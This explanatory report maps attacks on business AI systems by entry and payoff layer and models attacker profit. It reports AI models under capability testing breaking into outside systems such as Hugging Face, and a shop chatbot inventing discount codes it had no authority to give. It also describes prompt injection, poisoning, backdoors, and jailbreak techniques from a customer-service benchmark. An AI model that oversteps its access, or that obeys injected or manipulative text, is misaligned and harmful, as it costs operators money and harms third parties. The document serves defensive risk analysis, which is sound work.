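# Who gains from attacking an AI system: mapping threats across business processes, data and suppliers

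## What an AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software, data, people and business process around it. Companies use these systems to answer customers, pick suppliers and stop fraud. Because the systems influence where money and information go, some people could gain by tampering with them. A threat map is a table in which an organisation records who those people are, what each would gain and how they would get in. It extends the threat model, an older computer security tool that describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. A threat map puts more weight on the adversarial incentive, which is what a particular attacker expects to gain from an attack minus what they expect to pay for it.

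An attacker can tamper with an AI system without breaking into a computer. A customer can lie to a chatbot, a rival can put up a web page that the chatbot will later read, and a thief can hide malicious code in a free software package that the chatbot needs to run. These attacks go through what we can call the business layer, the data layer and the supply-chain layer, respectively. This is a working division that no standards body has published, and the boundaries between layers are not always clear.

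### One request, from chat window to payment

Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a page of the company's Secure AI Framework, describes a model as a pairing of code and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model turns input into output, such as a score or a stretch of text, and its effect on the world depends on what people have attached to it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the AI as one component of a larger system that includes sensors, storage and other software. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) counts a system as AI-enabled only if learned models materially influence behaviour that affects the outcome of the operation. A system whose model only draws a chart that nobody acts on does not qualify, and few attackers would have reason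 to attack it.

Imagine an online retailer that uses AI in four places:

- A customer-service agent chats with customers and can issue refunds. An agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, here by means of a language model with access to order records and the payment system.
- A purchasing assistant reads the web, compares goods and suppliers, and recommends what the retailer should buy and from whom.
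- A fraud detector scores each transaction. It learned to do so from past transactions that an outside company had labelled as honest or fraudulent, and the retailer still buys its labels there.
- A gateway, which is an open-source software package, passes requests from the agent and the assistant to the companies that host the language models. It holds the retailer's access keys, by which those companies recognise the retailer and bill it.

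A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Ordinary code receives the message, filters out input that looks malicious and attaches the customer's account number. Another program then assembles everything the model will see. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions to the agent. It then adds the conversation so far, the new message, and documents fetched by a search (the refund policy, the order record and perhaps a product page). Engineers call the use of fetched documents retrieval-augmented generation, because the model answers from them as well as from what it learned in training. The gateway adds a key and sends the bundle to the model company.

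The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer or a request, in a format that software can parse, to call the refund tool with a certain order number and amount. Output-handling code checks the request against any limits the retailer has set, the fraud detector scores the account, and the payment system issues the refund. The result then goes back into the model's input so the agent can tell the customer the money is on its way.

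The weak point in this chain is the bundle, because it mixes data with instructions. In the kettle request, the retailer's policy, the customer's complaint and a product page by an unknown author all reach the model as one run of text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Researchers have tried to separate data from instructions, for instance by teaching models to rank instructions by who gave them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge that the separation is still fragile, and hard to verify once a task takes several steps.

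How much this matters depends on the rest of the system. A chatbot that can only produce text will, at worst, reveal information or embarrass its owner. If it can also issue refunds, the same mistake costs money. Google notes that each added connection raises the potential impact of a successful attack.

### Five terms for attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a document, email or web page for the system to read. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of the ten main risks of language-model applications, and again ranked prompt injection first. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection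 Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the list if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident counts cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if attackers simply had easier ways to make money.

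Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in the data from which a model learns. For example, someone who gets a few thousand fraudulent orders labelled as honest may teach the retailer's detector to let similar orders through. Poisoned training data keeps affecting the model until somebody retrains or replaces it, whereas an injected prompt works only when the system reads it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, points out that a model may mistake part of a poisoned dataset for an instruction, so a single planted text can act as both poisoned data and an injected prompt.

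A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which a road-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a yellow square. The model behaved normally on other signs, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the backdoor. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by altering a model directly and offering it for download.

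A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, under the same name as a real dependency of PyTorch, a toolkit for building models. According to Smith and Ingram, the installer gave the public index priority over PyTorch's own, so developers who asked for the real package got the malicious one, which sent out usernames, system settings and personal files.

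A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, mentions both users' passwords and the keys that programs use to call AI services. The gateway's keys are the kind that programs use, and anyone who copies them can use the models at the retailer's expense.

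### Three layers, and other ways to cut the field

The business layer consists of the decisions, payments and workflows in which the AI system takes part. An attacker who works through this layer uses the process as the retailer built it. For example, a customer who received a working kettle tells the agent that it arrived broken.

The data layer is the information that the system learns from, retrieves or remembers. An attacker can target it by adding material to it, such as a false product review that the purchasing assistant will find.

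The supply-chain layer covers software, models, plug-ins, data and services from third parties. If someone puts malicious code into the next release of the gateway package, the retailer installs it along with the update.

Published frameworks divide AI systems differently. Google sorts the components of AI development into data, infrastructure, model and application. Smith and Ingram use five headings: learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Both classify by technical component, which suits engineers but leaves no obvious place for the refund policy. Allahbakhsh and colleagues come closer, with three layers: computational resources, the behaviour that learned models govern, and the objectives the operation is supposed to meet.

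Other publishers do not use layers. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE follows an attack through 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier frameworks for each covering only part of the field, and offers 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques instead. Cisco sells security products, and its comparison table gives its own framework full marks in every row, so the criticism is partly marketing. It is still fair to say that no single scheme has become the standard.

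The three layers are practical because they correspond roughly to different people who can do something about an attack: whoever sets the refund rules, whoever looks after the data, and whoever chooses and installs outside components. They are also few enough for a small organisation to fill in. However, they are coarse, so a fault in a graphics chip and a fault in a plug-in both count as supply chain, although they have little else in common.

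### Where attackers get in and where they collect

In many attacks, the attacker gets in through one layer, the entry layer, and gains in another, the payoff layer. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, gathers threat reports and recommends how serious each incident is. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will retrieve, and the assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. The attacker does this without stealing a password or changing a database. The entry layer here is the data layer, and the payoff layer is the business layer, where a decision has gone the attacker's way.

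Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy. An outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The retailer's customer-service agent is an obvious candidate because its job includes issuing refunds.

MITRE similarly separates the start of an attack from its result. Its initial access tactic covers how an adversary first gets a foothold, and its impact tactic includes cases where somebody has altered a business process to suit the adversary but the process still looks fine. Such cases are a good reason to write down the payoff layer, because a retailer that watches only its points of entry may never notice that its refunds have gone wrong.

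An attacker can seek the same gain through different parts of an AI system. Someone who wants an undeserved refund might lie to the agent, which is an attack through the business layer. They might instead get a doctored document into the files the agent searches, or plant code in the gateway to rewrite the model's replies. Tighter refund limits would reduce the gain in all three cases, while checking software updates would help only against the planted code.

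A single entry point can also lead to several payoffs. Malicious code in the gateway could alter replies to extract refunds, or copy customers' messages, a gain in the data layer. It could also steal the model keys; according to MITRE, criminals already resell access to AI services through hijacked accounts. Because the hosted model is an outside service, the entry and payoff would both lie in the supply-chain layer if the keys were stolen. Chang and colleagues likewise find that prompt injection against a group of cooperating agents serves mainly to hijack the agents' goals, but also helps attackers steal data and gain higher permissions. An organisation that records only the entry point therefore knows what to secure, but not who would want to attack it or how much damage they would do. Whether the attack would be worth a given attacker's trouble is a separate calculation that starts from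 the payoff.

### Two hard cases

The definitions of the supply-chain and data layers overlap. The supply-chain layer includes data from third parties, and the data layer includes information that the system retrieves or learns from. Much of what an AI system reads fits both.

Suppose a seller of kettles puts up a web page to sway the retailer's purchasing assistant. The page may hide instructions to the assistant, which would make it an indirect prompt injection, or it may just contain glowing reviews that the seller invented. Either way, the seller has what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to change something that the model will take in while it runs. The retailer never chose this author, has no contract with them and installs nothing from them, so the page may not belong under supply chain, even though it comes from a third party.

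A workable test for whether an attack comes through a supplier is whether replacing that supplier would stop it. Here there is no supplier to replace, and if the retailer blocks the page, the seller can publish another. The attack enters through the data layer, and the seller gains in the business layer when the retailer places an order. If the retailer subscribed to a product feed and the company behind it had written the same false claims, the test would give a different answer, because the retailer could cancel the subscription.

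The company that sells fraud labels is harder to classify, and published lists treat it differently. MITRE puts data under supply-chain compromise and mentions attackers who tamper with the work of outside labelling services. The Australian Signals Directorate also counts training data as part of the AI supply chain. OWASP's ten risks, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, have separate entries for supply chain and for data and model poisoning, and tampered labels from a vendor could go under either.

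By the replacement test, the entry layer depends on who did the tampering. If the labelling company is dishonest, one of its employees takes bribes, or an intruder has got into its systems, switching suppliers would end the problem, so the entry is the supply-chain layer. The false labels then pass into the data layer, and the attacker gains in the business layer when the detector accepts their orders. But a fraud ring might also disguise its orders so well that honest labellers mark them as genuine. Any other labelling company would probably make the same mistake, so the entry is then the data layer.

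A buyer can detect changes made to a dataset in transit by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one the seller publishes. According to the Australian guidance, this check does not detect changes made before publication. A file that the labelling company itself has corrupted will therefore pass.

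## When an attack is worth making

The retailer with the kettles could lose money through its refund agent, purchasing assistant, fraud detector or gateway, but most people able to exploit these weaknesses will never try, because the reward would not justify the effort. The adversarial incentive is an attacker's expected gain minus their expected cost. It depends on who is attacking, so one person may make a living from a weakness that is useless to another.

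Incentive depends on vulnerability, opportunity, capability and motive, but people often confuse it with these factors. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as an agent that takes a customer's word that a kettle arrived broken. Opportunity is being in a position to use that weakness, which here requires only an order. Capability covers skill, time and money. Lying to a chatbot takes little of these, whereas slipping code into the gateway takes a great deal. Motive is the reason for wanting to attack, such as greed or a grudge. A former employee with a grudge who knows the refund rules and can write convincing complaints may still leave the retailer alone because $40 is not worth a criminal record. A stranger with no grudge may attack the retailer every night if a script can do it.

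An attacker's motive determines what counts as a gain. Capability and opportunity mostly reduce the resources an attack requires, and a vulnerability makes it more likely to succeed.

### Intel's library of attackers

In the mid-2000s, risk managers at Intel kept having to reargue what words such as "spy" and "hacker" meant. They also noticed that the attackers with the most publicity got a disproportionate share of the company's security resources, which they called the "TV news effect". *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes their remedy, a library of 22 standard types of attacker. It includes the Competitor, the Mobster, the Government Spy and the Disgruntled Employee, along with people who mean no harm, such as an undertrained employee.

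Eight attributes define each type of attacker. Intent is hostile or friendly, and access is internal or external. The outcome is what the attacker hopes to achieve, such as theft or a business advantage, while the objective is what the attacker does to the asset to achieve it, such as copying or destroying it. Limits are how far the attacker will go in breaking the law. Resources range from those of one individual to those of a government, skill ranges from none to expert, and visibility is whether the attacker tries to hide. The team deliberately kept the number of types small because assessors had been working through dozens of combinations of money and skill for internal spies, one at a time, which could add weeks to an assessment.

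According to *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015), the team deliberately left motivation out of the library because they believed a company would defend itself the same way whether an attacker wanted fame or money. They changed their minds once they used the library in risk assessments. Motivation narrows down the likely targets, because a Mobster generally takes what is easy to convert into cash, and somebody who wants notoriety ignores anything the public would never see. It also affects how long an attack lasts. A nationalist spy may work quietly for years, while a vandal out for kicks soon moves on. Sometimes a company can deal with the motive itself, for instance by offering counselling to an angry employee before anything happens.

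Intel's list has ten motivations: Accidental, Coercion, Disgruntlement, Dominance, Ideology, Notoriety, Organizational Gain, Personal Financial Gain, Personal Satisfaction and Unpredictable. The team started with four and hoped each type of attacker would fit just one, but this proved too simple. They were surprised by how much an organisation's motive can differ from those of the people who work for it. The organisation's aims determine the target, but the person carrying out the attack may simply want a pay cheque, and this affects what they do. Casey thought this might explain why earlier attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motives had gone wrong.

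The list already suggests what different attackers would target at the retailer. A Mobster would go for refunds and the gateway's keys, since both are easy to turn into money. Somebody who wanted notoriety would rather trick the customer-service agent into an outrageous reply and post a screenshot. But the library doesn't include what an attack would cost or earn. It describes a Mobster as skilled, well resourced and willing to break the law, but even a Mobster will pass over a target that costs more to attack than it yields.

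### The attacker's profit

A simple formula for the attacker's expected profit is:

n(pB − c) − F − qS

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, B is the gain from each success and c is the cost of each attempt. F is a one-time cost to the attacker, such as the cost of writing a script. S is a sanction, such as a fine or a prison term expressed in money, and q is the chance of incurring it.

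The part in brackets is the average profit on one attempt before the fixed cost. If it is negative, more attempts add to the loss. If it is positive, an attacker who can repeat the attempt often enough will recover any fixed cost. The two cases below are invented, and both set S at zero, as an attacker might when working from a country where prosecution is unlikely.

In the refund case, a fraudster uses a script to send the retailer's agent 10,000 false complaints about broken goods. The script costs $500, and each attempt costs $0.10. One attempt in twenty succeeds and brings in $40, so the average attempt brings in $2, or $1.90 after its cost. Ten thousand attempts make $19,000, or $18,500 after paying for the script. The fraudster breaks even at the 264th attempt.

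In the targeted case, an attacker prepares one attack on one company, say forged supplier documents meant to steer one large order through the purchasing assistant. The attack has a 2% chance of success and would bring in $200,000, so the expected gain is $4,000. Preparing it costs $10,000, so the attacker should expect to lose $6,000. If the cost falls to a fifth of that, $2,000, the same attack has an expected profit of $2,000.

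| Case | n | p | B | c | F | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 10,000 | 0.05 | $40 | $0.10 | $500 | $18,500 |
| Targeted attack | 1 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $0 | −$6,000 |
| Targeted attack at a fifth of the cost | 1 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

In the targeted case, the company is equally hard to fool in the last two rows, and only the attacker's cost changes. The expected profit of $2,000 is an average, and someone who tried the attack once would have a 98% chance of losing the whole stake. A group that tried it on fifty companies would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, so such attacks suit people who can make many attempts.

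The formula is crude. It treats p as fixed, but somebody would probably notice 10,000 similar complaints, after which fewer would succeed. The chance of a sanction probably also rises with the number of attempts. If the refund fraudster faced a penalty worth $100,000, the fraud would become unprofitable once the chance of incurring it passed 18.5%.

The formula does not include the defender's damage, D, which need not equal B. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, warn against treating attacks as zero-sum, because a successful attacker's gain may differ from the victim's loss. A thief who copies the gateway's keys might resell access for a few hundred dollars and leave the retailer with a bill for tens of thousands. A kettle seller who sways the purchasing assistant might win a valuable contract while the retailer gets kettles that are only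 slightly worse. A defender can use the attacker's gain and costs to help judge the chance of an attack in a year, then multiply that chance by D to get the expected loss.

### What AI agents have done to the costs

The drop in cost in the targeted case is plausible. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collects cost comparisons between AI agents and human experts breaking into software. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, one agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws at about $8.80 per exploit, while an expert would cost an estimated 2.8 times as much. Zhu and colleagues built a team of agents that attacked websites through flaws not yet publicly known, at about $24 per successful exploit against an estimated $75 for a human. Lin and colleagues ran up to eight agents at once on a working company network of some 8,000 computers. Their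 system cost around $18 an hour and outperformed nine of ten human professionals, who cost about $60 an hour.

In the survey, costs fall by a factor of 2.8 to 8.9. The upper figure seems to come from comparing the human estimate in Fang's experiment, about $25, with the $2.77 that a different system spent on reproducing a known flaw. Those are different tasks, so the lower figure is more reliable. Even that reduction would make the targeted attack above profitable, cutting its cost to about $3,570 and turning the $6,000 loss into a profit of about $430.

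That arithmetic assumes that agents make every part of the attack cheaper, but not every part has been measured. Shahriar and colleagues found 52 papers on systems that discover vulnerabilities and 50 on systems that exploit them, but only two on keeping a foothold in a network and three on getting data out. An attacker who has broken in must still turn access into money, and nobody has measured well how much agents save at that stage. But some of the figures date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so break-ins are probably cheaper now.

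Agents also affect the rest of the formula. Several can work in parallel, which raises n. They reduce the expertise an attacker must have or hire, which is often a large part of F. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the underlying models often refused offensive tasks when asked directly, but completed them as part of an agent system. A cheaper attempt is of no use to an attacker who cannot profit from success, so Shahriar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the economic constraints on attackers begin to disappear once exploits become cheap and repeatable.

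### The argument for counting costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in a paper published in December 2022 that threat models should include such calculations. By then, thousands of papers had shown how to fool machine-learning models with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many of the methods calculate the alteration from the model's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input. Companies had taken little notice of this research. The paper predates the wide use of AI agents, so its evidence is now partly out of date. Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

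An attacker has to beat a whole system, of which the model is only one part. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers. The first looks for bots and scripts, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's. Only then do models judge the content of a post. A spammer who gets caught usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the repeated queries that many published attacks depend on would set off the bot detection. This account comes from a paper co-written by a Meta employee, and it doesn't count the spammers who got through. It supports the claim that fooling the content model is not enough, but it cannot show that the four layers work well.

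Another premise is that attackers and defenders both weigh costs. Any attacker with enough resources can succeed, so a defence works by making attacks more expensive or failure worse for the attacker. This premise rests partly on public remarks by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He said that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, and that the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without obvious traces. He also asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past its detection. This is one vendor's opinion, though few people in the industry would dispute the general principle.

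Attackers will therefore use cheap methods as long as these work. Researchers looked for evidence at a company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. Its system had analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The tricks they found were simple: blurred, cropped or stretched logos, company names in an unusual style, and pages with no logo at all. They saw nothing that looked like the result of gradient calculations, although they admit that only the attackers could confirm this. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page made well enough for the detector to confidently pass it as harmless. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database,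 which then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The number of queries an attack uses, which researchers often treat as its cost, is a poor measure of the effort involved. In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams managed all of them, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, who used the fewest queries, were two people who finished on the last day of the 42-day contest, though they said they had waited to see how others fared, so 42 days overstates their labour. The team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12, and the team with 9,982 had probably automated its work and spent little effort.

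One review covered all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. It found that 27% did not mention economics at all, and that the 57% that tried to measure cost often left out human time and expertise. Only 20% ran experiments on real systems, and 63% used images. These figures are good evidence of a gap in the research but not evidence about attackers, and the review notes that each paper may be sound on its own.

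They conclude that a threat model must include costs for both the attacker and the defender. A designer would estimate the attacker's benefit and cost to judge how likely an attack is, then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. The designer would then compare the risk with the price of a countermeasure.

### Incidents since 2022

Records of attacks on AI systems are poor, so it is hard to say how well this picture has held up. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), they write that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks tuned to a particular model. But they support this with works from 2023 and 2024, and Apruzzese is the lead author of one, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

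In 2022, attacking a model itself usually required calculation, and simple tricks mostly worked around the model. Prompt injection is a simple trick that works through the model itself using only text, so an attacker may now be able to attack the model without computing a gradient. Pustozerova and colleagues list officially catalogued vulnerabilities of agents in the data they read, the context they work from and the tools they use, including two in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot.

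Attackers have also begun to break into the software around the models. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), counts 28 flaws in AI products that attackers are known to have exploited. The products include tools for building models, gateways and agents. Attackers who broke into one of them, LangFlow, collected credentials, probably for model services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. These are old ways of making money, and LangFlow seems to have been attractive because it was easy to get into and gave access to valuable keys and computing power.

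Databases of AI incidents are less helpful than their size suggests. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, for example to people, rights, infrastructure or property. This excludes failed attacks, and it is debatable whether it includes a customer who simply lies to a refund agent. The paper's comparison of databases, as of July 2026, lists more than 16,600 entries in the OECD's monitor, which covers every kind of harm from AI, including many cases without an attacker. MITRE's collection of case studies had 31 entries, and a collection of anonymous reports by Grosse and colleagues had 32.

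Most of these databases draw on press reports rather than victims' accounts, so they probably miss the most profitable attacks. A retailer that lost $18,500 to false refund claims has little reason to tell a journalist, and neither does a fraudster who hopes to do it again. Counting attacks in the research literature doesn't solve this problem. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on AI agents, warns that its frequencies reflect what the literature covers, not how often attacks happen.

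### How many flaws attackers use

Ordinary software flaws have much better records, which allow a rough check on whether more weaknesses lead to more attacks. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), a November article based on VulnCheck's figures, official bodies had recorded over 100,000 new flaws since January, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people who search for flaws with AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

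Even if attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, they exploit more of them as the total grows. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones by the time of the article. It identified 884 in the whole of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Garrity counted 495 in the first half of 2026, which leaves 868 for the months since, roughly double the earlier monthly pace. Attackers have also become quicker. The median time from publication of a flaw to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

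Garrity could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general, so flaws found with AI do not seem to be more useful to attackers than others. This fits the idea that attackers need more than a vulnerability to have an incentive. Most flaws are presumably in software that few people run, or give access to nothing worth stealing, and finding more of them more easily does not change that.

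The 1.4% calls for caution, however, because it compares the flaws newly found to be exploited with the flaws published in the same period, and these are not the same flaws. Attackers often take up a flaw months or years after its publication, so some of this year's may still prove useful to them. The share was also higher, at 2.7%, in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck can count only exploitation that somebody noticed, and it sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix, so it benefits if they believe that few flaws matter. The share also doesn't measure the number of victims, and attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of companies.

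### Attackers who do not count the cost

The profit formula suits attackers who want money and can estimate their likely profit. Intel's list also includes activists, who may act from Ideology, and vandals, who may want Notoriety. Clubic mentions the sabotage of refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, which France attributes to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attackers presumably earned nothing from the spoiled food, so the case is a good example of an attack made for reasons other than money, although it did not target AI.

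B can stand for whatever the attacker values, such as publicity or harm to an enemy, but if it can be any size, every attack looks worthwhile after the event and the formula predicts nothing. The costs are easier to estimate. Even a government has a limited number of skilled people, and given two routes to the same result, it would normally choose the one that uses fewer resources. Motive also narrows down the targets when no money is involved, as Intel found with attackers who seek attention.

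Expected profit is little help in predicting what reckless or irrational people will do. The 2007 library includes a Reckless Employee and an Irrational Individual, and its possible objectives include "Don't Care", for people who have no rational plan or who decide on the spot. A defender can still assess what these people are able to reach and how much damage they could do there.

Another objection is that defenders cannot know an attacker's costs. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the human effort from the time it takes to write the code for an attack, though they admit that this is imperfect. A rough guess is sometimes enough. The refund fraud above is profitable at any success rate over 0.375%, so it would still be worthwhile if the retailer had overestimated the rate by a factor of thirteen. But the targeted attack is profitable only if it costs less than $4,000, so a defender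 who knows only that the cost is between $1,000 and $10,000 cannot tell whether it is worth making. It is better to record that uncertainty than to make up a number. The defender can at least measure p, perhaps better than the attacker can, by sending test complaints to its own agent.

Many security researchers would object that defenders should assume the worst case, since a system that is safe only as long as attackers are ignorant or lazy will fail when a better attacker comes along. This objection has some merit. Song and Mittal, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, found that attackers with limited knowledge of a model do much better against it than earlier estimates had suggested. Pustozerova and colleagues also want companies to prepare for sophisticated attacks on agents, even though these are rare now, because the damage could be large.

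Apruzzese and colleagues accept the worst-case assumption for research, but point out that security evaluations cost money and that companies reasonably deal with common threats first. The retailer can use both approaches, assuming a fully informed attacker when it tests whether its refund limits hold and using estimates of gain and cost to decide what to test first. Those estimates can go out of date. If attempts keep getting cheaper, an attack that the retailer rightly ignored last year may be profitable now.

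### Breaches that nobody planned

Some breaches happen even though no person planned an attack or stood to gain from one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models whose hacking abilities it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information they could use in the test (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). SC Media (2026) reported that an Anthropic model under evaluation had also compromised outside systems.

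The formula doesn't help predict such events, because there is no B for any human being, while D can be considerable. Intel's Accidental motivation comes closest, though Intel had in mind a well-meaning employee who makes a mistake, and here a program carried out the intrusion. Pustozerova and colleagues separate incidents caused by an AI from attacks on an AI, and note that reports about attacks need more information about the attacker. To the affected company, the intrusion may look much like any other. A list of people who would profit from attacking the company would not have included an AI developer running a test, so the company has to consider such accidents separately, based on what an outside agent could reach and how much harm it could do.

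## Winning money and favours from AI systems that decide for a business

The simplest way to make money from the retailer's AI system is to ask the customer-service agent for a refund. The agent is there to issue refunds, and anyone with an order can talk to it. Strangers can also try to get something valuable from AI systems that approve insurance claims, rank job applicants or reset website passwords. Attackers both enter and profit through the business layer, so they need no technical access. Many of the people who try this are customers who want a bigger discount or applicants who want an interview, and they would not call themselves attackers.

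Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, an article on a Russian news site, retells a British shop owner's account of a customer who talked the shop's chatbot into a discount. The chatbot only answered questions and had no authority to give discounts. The customer chatted to it for an hour about maths and percentages, then asked about percentages off an imaginary order and acted impressed. The chatbot invented a 25% discount code and later raised the offer to 80%. The customer placed an £8,000 order, expecting to pay a fifth of that, and threatened to sue when the owner objected. The owner cancelled the order.

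The only source for the story is the owner, and stories like it are unreliable. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that viral screenshots of McDonald's assistant writing software were probably fake, and that Chipotle called a similar post about its own bot Photoshopped. The threat to sue still had some basis, because courts hold businesses to what their chatbots tell customers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). A promise may therefore be worth money even if the chatbot cannot pay anything out.

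### Cheaper attempts at an old fraud

People were defrauding companies on a large scale before AI agents arrived. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) cites US government reports that put 2025 fraud losses at roughly $16–18 billion, and points out that AI agents did not cause them.

Human clerks limit fraud partly by accident. A caller has to wait in a queue, a clerk may recognise the voice, and the next clerk may not believe the same story. An AI agent can talk to thousands of customers at once, and unless it is connected to past records, it starts each conversation afresh. In the formula for the attacker's profit, the cost of an attempt c therefore falls to almost nothing and the number of attempts n can grow very large.

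Automation also makes a successful lie easier to copy. Every customer talks to the same model with the same instructions, so a story that worked once will probably work again for somebody else, though not always, because the model's replies vary a little. Only the person who worked out the script bears the fixed cost F, so anyone who copies it can profit without having to recover F first.

### A benchmark of greedy customers

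How often such requests succeed is the subject of a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, that Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, built for customer service. It covers ten domains: an airline, a hotel, a bank, a car dealer, an electronics hotline, an online store, a second-hand marketplace, a housing site, a healthcare portal and a games shop. In each one, a system prompt gives the model its role and tells it to be brief, pleasant and faithful to company policy. Zhang then attacks it with ten scripts per domain, 100 in all, from five families of technique:

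- In role play, the customer claims to be a manager or assigns the model a role with more authority.
- Obfuscation disguises the request with an encoding or odd characters.
- Payload splitting breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model is to join and act on.
- An adversarial suffix adds pressure, nonsense characters or a link to the request.
- Instruction manipulation tells the model to forget its rules.

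Zhang gave every script to five models and kept only the first reply from each, for a total of 500. Two of the five models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored each reply from 0 to 5. A flat refusal gets 0, and a refusal with a useful alternative gets 3. A reply gets 4 if the agent agreed but said it lacked the access to carry out the request, and 5 if it agreed and appeared to carry it out. Zhang counts 4 and 5 as successful attacks.

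The airline was the easiest target, with a success rate of about 56%, followed by the hotel at 28%. The bank, the car dealer and the electronics hotline had rates of 13–17%, and the housing site, the healthcare portal and the marketplace only 2–6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the airline and each other domain lies entirely above zero. However, each domain has only ten scripts, and the requests differ between domains. The healthcare scripts are mostly requests for private records, while the airline examples are requests for a refund or a waived fare difference, which a model may well treat as harmless. The system prompt also tells the model to follow the airline's policies without stating them, so the model cannot tell from the prompt whether a waiver is allowed. The ranking may therefore reflect the requests more than the industries.

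Zhang used a regression to adjust the results by model for differences between domains and judges:

| Model | Successful attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 gave in more often than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not always harder to fool. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Zhang computed them by resampling individual scores, and two judges' scores of the same reply are hardly independent.

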